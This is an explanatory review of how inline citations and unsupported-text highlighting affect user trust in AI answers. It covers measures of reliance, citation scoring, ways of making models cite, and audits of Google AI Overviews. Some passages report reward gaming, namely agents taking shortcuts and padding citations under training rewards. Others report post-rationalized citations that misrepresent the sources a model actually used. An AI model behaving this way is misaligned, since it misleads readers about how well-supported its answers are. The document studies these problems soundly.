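# Inline Citations and Highlighted Unsupported Text in AI Answers: Effects on User Trust

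## What it means to trust an AI answer the right amount

Designers add inline citations and span highlighting to AI-written answers to help people judge how far to trust them. An inline citation is a marker, usually a small number, next to a statement that points to the source that supposedly supports it. Span highlighting colours the parts of an answer that an automatic detector flags as unsupported or uncertain (some designs also colour the reliable parts). Both appear mostly in retrieval-augmented answers, which a language model writes after a search step supplies it with documents. Some developers also force citations, using the prompt, the training or the software to require that every factual statement either has a citation or is left out of the answer.

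Language models sometimes make errors that read just as fluently as their correct statements, so neither more trust nor less is an improvement in itself. Readers are better off only if they accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones, and that gain outweighs any loss on the other count. Experiments can test whether citations and highlights have this effect or just make readers accept more or less of everything, but understanding those experiments requires a few terms.

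### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and how old he was when it came out. A retrieval-augmented system has two main parts, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes as a retriever and a generator. The retriever searches a collection of documents for relevant text. The generator, typically a large language model, writes an answer from what the retriever found. Say the retriever returns two passages here. The first comes from an encyclopedia and gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, along with the title of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and its release date, November 1968. The second comes from a Beatles discography and dates the White Album to the same month. The software puts both passages into the model's input together with the question, and out comes this:

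> George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, which came out in November 1968 (source 1). He was 25 years old at the time (source 1). The Beatles released the White Album in the same month (source 2). *Wonderwall Music* was the soundtrack to a film (source 1).

The markers in brackets are the inline citations. A claim is one statement that a reader can check by itself, so the first sentence contains two claims, the title and the date. A span is any continuous stretch of text, from one word to several sentences, and it doesn't have to match a claim. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed people an answer that dated one of Beyoncé's films to 2002, while the source paragraph gave 2003. They coloured the answer on a scale from red to green in two ways. In the word-level version, an error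 affected the colour of only the word or few words that contained it. In the phrase-level version, it made the whole phrase redder, including the correct words.

The usual test of whether a source supports a claim comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which uses Harrison's album as its running example. A claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it when "According to the passage" is added to the front. "According to the passage, George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released" passes, although the passage never gives his age. The listener can subtract one date from another, once someone has worked out from the earlier sentences who "he" is and what "at the time" refers to. The claim about the film fails because neither passage mentions a film, but the marker next to it looks exactly like the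 others.

The claim about the film is true, even though the cited source doesn't support it. *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack, and the model could have learned that in training. A claim can also be supported but false. If the encyclopedia had misprinted Harrison's year of birth as 1934, the model would have written that he was 34, and the citation would have supported that false claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) makes the converse point, that an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition so that it could be measured separately. Even a flawless detector of unsupported text would therefore highlight the true sentence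 about the film and leave the false age unmarked.

Wallat and colleagues point out that a model may answer from its training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations were of this kind. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page that confirms it. This makes no difference to someone checking that one claim, since the page does confirm it. It matters more to someone who takes a row of good citations as a sign that the system generally works from its documents.

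### Attitude and behaviour

Research on trust in automation predates chatbots, and most later work takes its terms from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). The paper defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In studies of AI answers, readers report their trust on a rating scale, and experimenters usually measure reliance by checking whether the reader's final decision agrees with the answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a judgement about the case at hand.

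Trust influences reliance but, as Lee and See note, does not completely determine it. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Someone may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it is worth. Workload and people's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance. People may also rely on systems they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted the competence of AI systems and complained about made-up facts and bad mathematics, but used the systems anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

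Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their actual use of automation. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. That average deserves some caution, because the individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, some came from groups of six people, and none involved reading AI answers. A later version of the review, by Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that more reliable automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

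Evidence on AI advice is consistent with this. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that, among dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Doctors with higher trust were better at switching to the AI's advice when it was right but worse at rejecting it when it was wrong.

Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked about the particular advice a person had just read, and the answers tracked reliance more closely than those from general trust scales did, as one would expect if a broad attitude is a poor guide to a single decision. But even a well-made rating can't show on its own whether higher trust is sensible. In the Beyoncé experiment, 104 employees of a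 technology company rated several designs of the same answer, about half of which was wrong. Their trust went up when the phrases were colour-coded, perhaps because the system was pointing out its own errors, or perhaps because the colours just looked competent. Do and colleagues collected only ratings, not decisions, so the result fits either explanation.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

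Over-reliance means accepting an answer or claim that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Lee and See give an example of each, using the older terms "misuse" and "disuse". The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

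Counting how often people agree with an AI cannot separate these errors from good judgement, because the count includes agreement with both right and wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported such a count. They also note that a person who agrees with a correct answer may simply have known it already, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to decide first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. This is a clean design, but it fits search assistants less well, because people often ask them questions without having an answer of their own.

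The ability at issue is discrimination, meaning how much more often a reader accepts right answers than wrong ones. Psychologists measure it with a quantity called d-prime, from signal detection theory:

d-prime = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the reader, and that right answers seem sounder on average, though the two groups overlap. The reader accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rates for both right and wrong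 answers, but it doesn't change the distance between the two groups' averages. That distance is d-prime, and when it is zero, the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI answers, 80 are right. Without any tool, a reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The reader therefore makes 80 good decisions, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones.

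| Reader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d-prime | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tool | 95% | 80% | 0.8 | 80 |
| With a tool that only breeds suspicion | 79% | 50% | 0.8 | 73 |
| With a tool that informs | 95% | 40% | 1.9 | 88 |

The suspicious reader catches 10 wrong answers instead of 4, but also rejects about 17 right answers instead of 4, and so makes fewer correct decisions overall. This reader is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 15 points to 29 only because 95% was already close to the ceiling. On the z scale the gap is unchanged, and only the threshold for accepting an answer has moved. The informed reader does get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and is the only one of the three who beats the score of 80 that comes from accepting everything.

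Extra suspicion could help the reader under two conditions. The first is that accepting a wrong answer does more than about twice the damage of rejecting a right one, as it might with drug doses. The second is that a larger share of the answers are wrong. If only 50 of the 100 answers are right, the reader without a tool makes 57 or 58 good decisions and the suspicious reader makes 64 or 65. Experimenters often add errors to their studies so that they have something to measure. As a result, a tool that only makes readers more suspicious can look successful in the laboratory and do harm in a product that is usually right. In such studies, d-prime, or at least separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is more informative than overall accuracy.

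Real readers do not score very well. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this measure to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d-prime of roughly 0.4. Unlike the invented reader above, people also leaned towards rejecting the advice. In some of the studies, such as the one on deepfakes, they had committed to a judgement before seeing the advice, and someone who has not may be much easier to persuade. In the four datasets where the AI also explained itself, Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall gain in discrimination.

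Calibration is the match between a reader's confidence in answers and how often those answers are right. It differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a reader who is 80% sure of each one is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 20 are wrong. A reader who is 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both. The researchers showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.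 When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination both improved, so changing only the presentation can help.

The same distinction applies to models' confidence scores, and so to any highlighting based on them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that these scores can match a model's average error rate quite well and still be mediocre at identifying which answers are wrong. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding over half of the valid ones.

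### At a glance, or by checking

A citation or highlight could improve discrimination in two ways. A reader may glance at it and treat it as a sign of quality without opening any sources, or may use it to check the answer.

The first route works only if the sign differs between good claims and bad ones. If forced citation puts a marker on every claim, including the one about the film, the mere presence of a marker cannot help readers pick out the bad claim. At most, it can change how readily they accept claims overall. Highlighting looks more promising because it marks only some spans, but it can inform readers only to the extent that the detector behind it is right.

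Checking takes more effort. A reader who doubts the sentence about the film has to open the encyclopedia passage, read it and notice that it doesn't mention a film. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide this process into skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. Any of these steps can fail, since people may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it and miss the error. They argue that sources help because they make verification easier, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. Highlighting could also help people check, by showing them where to look first. But checking the cited source shows only whether it supports the answer, not whether the source is correct. With the misprinted date of birth, a careful reader who opened the page and did the subtraction would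 become more confident that Harrison was 34.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes from earlier experiments that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. To find out whether people read the source or simply trusted the citation, experimenters have to record more than the final decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends also recording clicks on sources and follow-up questions. Acceptance figures don't distinguish someone who accepted a correct answer after reading the source from someone who accepted it because it had a citation, unless the cited page doesn't support the claim.

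## How systems are made to cite their sources

Developers add citations to an answer in five main ways. They can instruct a model to cite as it writes, train it to do so, have it select source passages first and write only from those, use software to copy exact quotations from the documents, or search for sources after the text is written. They can also add a forced-citation rule to any of these methods. The methods differ a good deal in how often the cited source supports the claim, and researchers usually compare them on two scores.

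### Citation recall and citation precision

Both scores come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Several citations can support a claim jointly, and a claim without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a fully supported claim. A citation doesn't count as helping if it doesn't support the claim by itself and the other citations still fully support the claim without it.

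Suppose the answer about George Harrison's album had cited its two sources, the encyclopedia (1) and the Beatles discography (2), more freely.

| Claim | Sources cited | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It came out in November 1968 | 1, 2 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| He was 25 at the time | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
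| The White Album came out in the same month | 1, 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |

Four of the five claims have full support, so recall is 80%. Five of the seven citations contribute, so precision is about 71%. The discography doesn't contribute in the second row because it doesn't mention *Wonderwall Music*. Both the discography and the encyclopedia contribute in the fourth row because both are needed to show that the two albums came out in the same month.

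If the model had left the marker off the film claim, recall would still be 80%, but precision would rise to 83% (five of six). If it had dropped the claim, recall would be 100%. A system can therefore raise its recall by leaving out a true sentence, and neither score measures the loss. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the answer was just the top search result, with a citation to itself. It scored almost perfectly on both measures but was unnaturally long, and a version cut to two sentences left out much of the requested information.

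In their own scoring, Gao and colleagues counted sentences instead of claims and used a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another. Its labels matched those of human raters 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. The model is known to handle partial support poorly because it can only output yes or no.

### Instructing a model to cite

The simplest method uses only a prompt. In the basic version that Gao and colleagues tested, software gave the model the question, five numbered passages of about 100 words each, an instruction to cite them, and two worked examples. The model inserted the passage numbers as it wrote its answer. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a recall of 74% and a precision of 73% on factual questions about Wikipedia topics, but only 51% and 50% on open "how" and "why" questions. An early LLaMA model not trained to follow instructions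 reached a recall of 11% on the factual set. It could copy facts from the passages, but it often cited the wrong passage or none.

Nothing in this method ties the number to the passage. The model predicts "2" in the same way as it predicts any other piece of text, and it can get it wrong in the same way. Newer models still do. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, compared systems on questions about scientific literature, GPT-5 with a search tool had a recall of 46% and a precision of 68%. (These questions call for long reports, so the figures don't show that GPT-5 cites worse than the ChatGPT of 2023.)

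A simple way to improve citations is to have the model write several answers and keep the best-cited one. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On the factual questions, this raised the score from 74% to 85%. When human raters checked a sample of the answers, recall rose less, from 75% to 79%. Part of the larger gain is probably an artefact, because the researchers used the same scorer to choose the answers and to grade them.

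Prompts can also ask models to link individual phrases. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models put numbered tags around key facts in the user's question and around the matching words in the answer. Software then turned the tags into coloured highlights. The prompts included eight worked examples for each type of task, because models had difficulty tagging from an instruction alone. The tags link the answer to the question, not to retrieved documents, so they can't show whether a fact from outside the question has a source.

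### Training a model to cite

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early models trained to answer questions with supporting references, which in GopherCite's case were verbatim quotations. Both projects had people compare answers, then trained the models to favour the kind people preferred. Gao and colleagues point out that the results were hard to reproduce because the models were closed and used commercial search engines. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) used detailed rewards instead of a single overall grade. Projects since then have largely used other models to grade answers.

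In one current method, Zhu and colleagues train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to run searches on a research question and write a report in which tags mark each cited claim. A second model grades each claim. A cited claim gets 1 point if the sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. An uncited claim gets full marks if it didn't need a citation, as with a linking phrase, and 0 if it did, as with a factual statement. The grader also checks whether the cited text is relevant, and the software combines the two grades. Citations account for a fifth of the total reward, and half depends on whether the report covers what the question called for. Training then makes the model more likely to write reports like those that earned higher rewards.

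This training raised the recall of Qwen3-8B with a search tool from 40% to 72% and its precision from 54% to 92%, well above GPT-5's scores on the same questions. Most of the improvement came from first training the model to imitate 200 worked examples produced by GPT-5.1, rather than from the reward. This first step alone brought recall to 61% and precision to 84%.

Training breaks down where the reward and good citation come apart. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents to answer questions that take many searches but have a short answer. They split each question into single statements, about ten in one test set. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the number of statements that the cited pages supported fell from 6.2 to 5.3, as the agents learned to take shortcuts. With an added reward for supported statements it rose to 6.6. But this reward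 needed guarding as well:

- The researchers counted at most 20 cited addresses, so that an agent couldn't collect points by citing everything it had found.
- They required each supported statement to connect to the final answer through other supported statements. Without this check, agents found facts that fitted one statement but had nothing to do with the answer.
- They gave the citation reward 30% of the weight. At 50%, the smaller of their two models dropped from 50% to 42% correct answers on one benchmark, perhaps because the citations distracted it from finding the answer.

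### Selecting the passages first

A different approach is to choose the sources before the model writes. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), the model selects relevant spans from the documents, plans which spans each sentence will use, and then writes the sentences one at a time from their assigned spans. The system keeps a record of these assignments and uses them to cite each sentence.

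*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool of the same name that answers questions about scientific papers. A search step finds the 50 most relevant passages. A model then goes through them paper by paper, extracts verbatim quotes, and discards any paper that has nothing useful. It groups the quotes under headings and writes the report section by section, citing as it goes. A report took two and a half minutes on average and cost about 50 cents. The tool had the best citation scores of any system in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, with a recall of 81% and a precision of 92%. It did worse than most of the commercial systems on a second benchmark, of general research reports, though that comparison is a little unfair because the tool was built for scientific literature.

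Selecting quotes limits what the model can draw on, but the model still paraphrases them, and it can misread a quote as easily as a full page. Quotes also lack their original context. When Gao and colleagues replaced five full passages with short extracts from ten, the answers became slightly more correct, but citation recall fell from 74% to 65%.

### Letting software copy the quotation

A model may change a quotation when it types it out, so software can copy the text from the source instead. The developer Simon Willison traces this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it deterministic quoting, and notes that building it used to take complicated code. Some AI companies now offer it as a ready-made feature.

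Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* explains how its Claude models cite sources. A developer supplies documents and turns citations on. Software splits the text into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The model writes its answer and marks, in a fixed internal format, which source sentences belong to each part. Software then converts these marks into the exact quoted text and its location, given as a character range for a plain text file or a page number for a PDF. In the documentation's example, the source has two sentences, one about green grass and one about a blue sky. The words "the grass is green" in the answer are returned with the first sentence and its position attached.

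This prevents invented sources and incorrect quotations. In the May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the documents. The November version no longer has that sentence, though Anthropic tells developers in its sample code that the feature will not return locations that nobody supplied. A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. For example, the claim that *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack could come with an accurate quotation of the album's release date.

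The feature doesn't guarantee citations either, so the documentation warns developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has one. The response to a prompt for only structured data may contain few citations or none. The feature can't cite images, or scanned pages without readable text.

### Finding sources afterwards

The remaining method adds citations to a finished answer. Software searches for the passage that best matches each sentence and cites it. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), some systems instead use the model's internal activity to trace each part of the answer to its source, which gives fine-grained links but needs more computation. Adding sources afterwards is fairly uncommon in research. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that 18% of the methods that use external evidence work this way, while 58% retrieve documents before writing.

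Citation quality depends on what text the model was given when it wrote. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall on the factual questions was 27%, compared with 74% when the model saw the passages first and cited them as it wrote. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct, but they didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the search to find a match.

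The gap nearly disappears if the model writes from retrieved passages and only the citation markers are added later. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote and cited its own answers, with a citation recall of 61% and a precision of 58%. The researchers then removed its markers and had a much smaller model, trained only to add citations, insert new ones. Recall was 55% and precision was 66%. The small model cited more cautiously, but the two did about equally well overall.

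Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches more broadly, mostly with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored citations against lists of known correct sources, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones above. On a set of claims for fact-checking, the more elaborate method of citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the listed sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and found 74% of the sources. Human raters judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The researchers therefore recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. Their results also suggest that timing matters less than giving the model retrieved documents, which raised correctness on the fact-checking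 set from 27% to 77% for citing while writing, a larger difference than the one between the two approaches.

### What forcing adds, and what it costs

All five methods can leave factual sentences without a citation. Forced citation adds a rule against this, which can be applied in the prompt, in training or in software. In a prompt, the rule is a request that the model may not follow. In training, it is a penalty, like the 0 that Zhu and colleagues give to an uncited factual claim, which makes such claims rarer but doesn't exclude them. Software can enforce the rule strictly by splitting the finished answer into sentences and checking each for a citation. If one is missing, the program deletes the sentence, sends it back to the model to rewrite, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

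Such a program can check either that a sentence has a citation marker or that the cited source supports it. Checking for a marker is easy and reliable, but the film claim has a marker and would pass. Checking for support requires another model, which makes mistakes. If that model judges each sentence correctly 85% of the time, as the scorer of Gao and colleagues did, and its mistakes are independent, it will misjudge at least one sentence in about 56% of five-sentence answers. The newer grader that Zhang, Lv and colleagues used agreed with human judgement 95% of the time, which would reduce this to about 22%.

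Even a perfect check removes true and useful statements along with the invented ones. Singh and colleagues found this when they built Ai2 Scholar QA, whose first version could only summarise the quotes it had extracted. When the search had turned up nothing good, it summarised those quotes anyway and failed to answer the question. Over 30% of the questions in their test set also needed background information that they didn't necessarily ask for. Singh and colleagues relaxed the rule, so the model may now write from memory where sources are lacking, as long as it labels the text "LLM Memory".

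The experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest the same. On the open questions, ChatGPT's answers from memory contained 19% of the key points in the reference answers. With retrieved passages and an instruction to cite, they contained 12%. The citation rule is probably not the only cause, since irrelevant passages also distracted the model. But a system that must cite everything can't fill in missing points from memory. Refusals lose even more information. With the Harrison answer, a program that refuses whenever one claim fails would withhold four supported claims because a true sentence about a film failed the check.

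The other drawback is pressure to attach a weak source. Under the scoring rule of Zhu and colleagues, an uncited factual claim scores 0. The same claim with a relevant source that partly supports it scores about 0.67 out of 1, the harmonic mean of 0.5 for support and 1 for relevance. With a useless source it also scores 0, so a bad citation never scores worse than a missing one. It may even score slightly better, because up to 1.6% of the total reward depends on how many different sources the report cites, up to a maximum of six. The model could also drop the claim, but then it may lose points for content. Citation precision, as Gao and colleagues define it, does fall when a useless source is cited. In the Harrison answer, the marker on the film claim lowers precision from 83% to 71%. A developer who requires citations and tracks only recall would miss this drop.

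### When the cited source wasn't the one used

A source can fully support a claim without having played any part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Recall and precision test for support but not for causal effect. Citations that software finds after the answer is written can meet the causal condition only by luck, because the wording is already fixed when the search begins. Selecting passages before writing gives the best chance of meeting it, but the model may still write what it would have written without them.

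Their test of post-rationalization used Command R+, a 2024 model built for retrieval-augmented answers. They asked it real search questions and collected short phrases from its answers that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". Then they added each phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase contains no claim, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should not cite the altered document for it. When the altered document was random, the model cited it in 12% of the cases where the phrase came up again. This rose to 57% for documents that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

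This is good evidence that the model often placed citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory. The model could have taken the fact from the original passage and then cited every other document that contained the same words. The 57% is also a rate for altered documents in one condition, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues say that the test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that one model is a narrow basis for conclusions.

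Data from search products show a similar gap between citing a page and using it. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, examined answers to about 600 prompts. Perplexity cited 16 sources per prompt on average, Google 12 and ChatGPT 7. They also used shared wording, position and repeated mentions to score how strongly each cited page seemed to shape the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for the other two. The score can't establish how much a page actually influenced the answer, since a page may supply one decisive number and share hardly any wording with it.

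This makes no difference to a reader checking a single claim against a simple page. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters more in law and medicine, where the documents are so complex that readers may be unable to judge the support for themselves and must partly trust that the system worked from them. It also matters when sources change. If the encyclopedia corrects a date, a model that works from the page will give the new date, while one that answers from memory may repeat the old date and cite the corrected page for it.

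Contested claims are harder to check, even for a careful reader. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for support will tend to find pages that agree and miss those that don't. A reader who opens the cited page will find the claim there but can't tell from that page that other pages contradict it.

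## How often the cited source supports the claim

Auditors of commercial products, unlike researchers who build their own citing systems, can't inspect every passage the system retrieves. They instead submit questions, save the answers, download the cited pages and usually have a language model compare the answers with the pages. Their estimates of how many cited claims the pages support range from under half to about 90%. The estimates vary partly because the products and questions differ, and partly because the auditors counted differently.

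### The Washington University audit

The broadest audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), but for 65% of those phrased as questions.

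Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, checked the overviews in two steps. It first split each overview into single factual claims and replaced pronouns with names, so that each claim made sense alone. A short overview about the dates, venues and broadcasters of an American football event became 13 claims. The model then received the claims and the full text of every page the overview cited, and gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

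| Label | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*; a cited page states this directly |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one cited page has 2024 and another 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
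| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella are on sale at AXS; the cited pages name only other sellers |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support, which puts 89% of claims in the supported group. Most of the remaining 11% are claims that no cited page mentions. For about 4% of all claims, a cited page contradicts the overview or the cited pages disagree with each other.

To test the labels, two people re-examined 100 claims, 20 for each label, and ended up agreeing with the model on 98. In both errors, the model had been too generous. Weighted by how common each label is, the model's accuracy is about 95.6%. This estimate is uncertain because the "clear" label covers 85% of all claims, and one error in 20 checks is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. When splitting 100 overviews into claims, the model got only 24 of 1,379 claims wrong, but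 it missed 273 facts, about one in six, and so never checked them.

Xu and colleagues describe their figure as an upper limit, with good reason. They didn't download posts from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those posts supported the failed claims in every overview that cited one, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live data also caused false alarms. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were counted as supported, largely because weather pages had changed by the time the software saved them.

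Other choices, however, lowered the failure rate. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it (the median overview cited eight), even if the link next to the claim led to a different page. The "vague" label was also lenient. In one worked example in the model's instructions, the claim "The iPhone 16 has an improved camera system" passes although the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades". That claim would fail the "according to the passage" test of Rashkin and colleagues. Counting vague claims as unsupported raises the failure rate to about 15%, so 11% is an upper limit only under a fairly generous definition of support.

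### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews. According to the newspaper's article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Among correct answers, the share not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%.

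*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, shows that the support figures are based on far fewer searches. Oumi kept only overviews whose links all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find, which left 1,609 from February. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question, but judged support on every claim in the overview.

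The comparison between October and February uses only 158 searches. In Webb's breakdown, 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones. They would be about 42% and 60% of the correct answers alone, so the newspaper's wording slightly understates both.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions built by OpenAI, and Google said that the set contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller version that Google corrected itself. This is a reasonably good response to the complaint about wrong answers, which hardly affect the support figures anyway, because Oumi compared claims with the cited passages and not with OpenAI's answers. But the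 corrected set also consists of trivia questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether SimpleQA reflects what people search for.

Two of the newspaper's examples show different ways a citation can fail. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was imprecise, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the right page, which lists him.

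### Why one figure is 11% and the other over half

Most of the difference between the two headline figures disappears once both count the same thing.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Claims per overview | 13 | 3 |
| Text compared with each claim | All cited pages in full | Only the passages the links pointed to |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
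| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58% | 52% to 61% |

(The last figure is a range because Webb doesn't say how many of the wrong answers were fully supported.)

The 11% is the share of claims that lacked support, while "more than half" is the share of overviews with at least one such claim. Longer overviews have more chances to include one. If each of 13 claims had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims. The actual figure was 42%, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did.

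The claim-level rates still differ, at 11% and 33%. One likely cause is that the two teams use different standards of support. If the fact is two paragraphs below the linked passage, Xu and colleagues count the claim as supported, but Oumi doesn't. Webb concedes that Gemini may have used text outside the linked passages. The questions also differ. Over a third of the overviews in the Washington University audit were about sports, where recent news pages presumably state most of the facts outright, while SimpleQA's questions are about more obscure facts. Neither team tried the other's method on its own answers, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

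### Health questions

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 medical questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by doctors. Google answered 96% of them with an AI overview. In response to a parent whose child had bumped their head, Google advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

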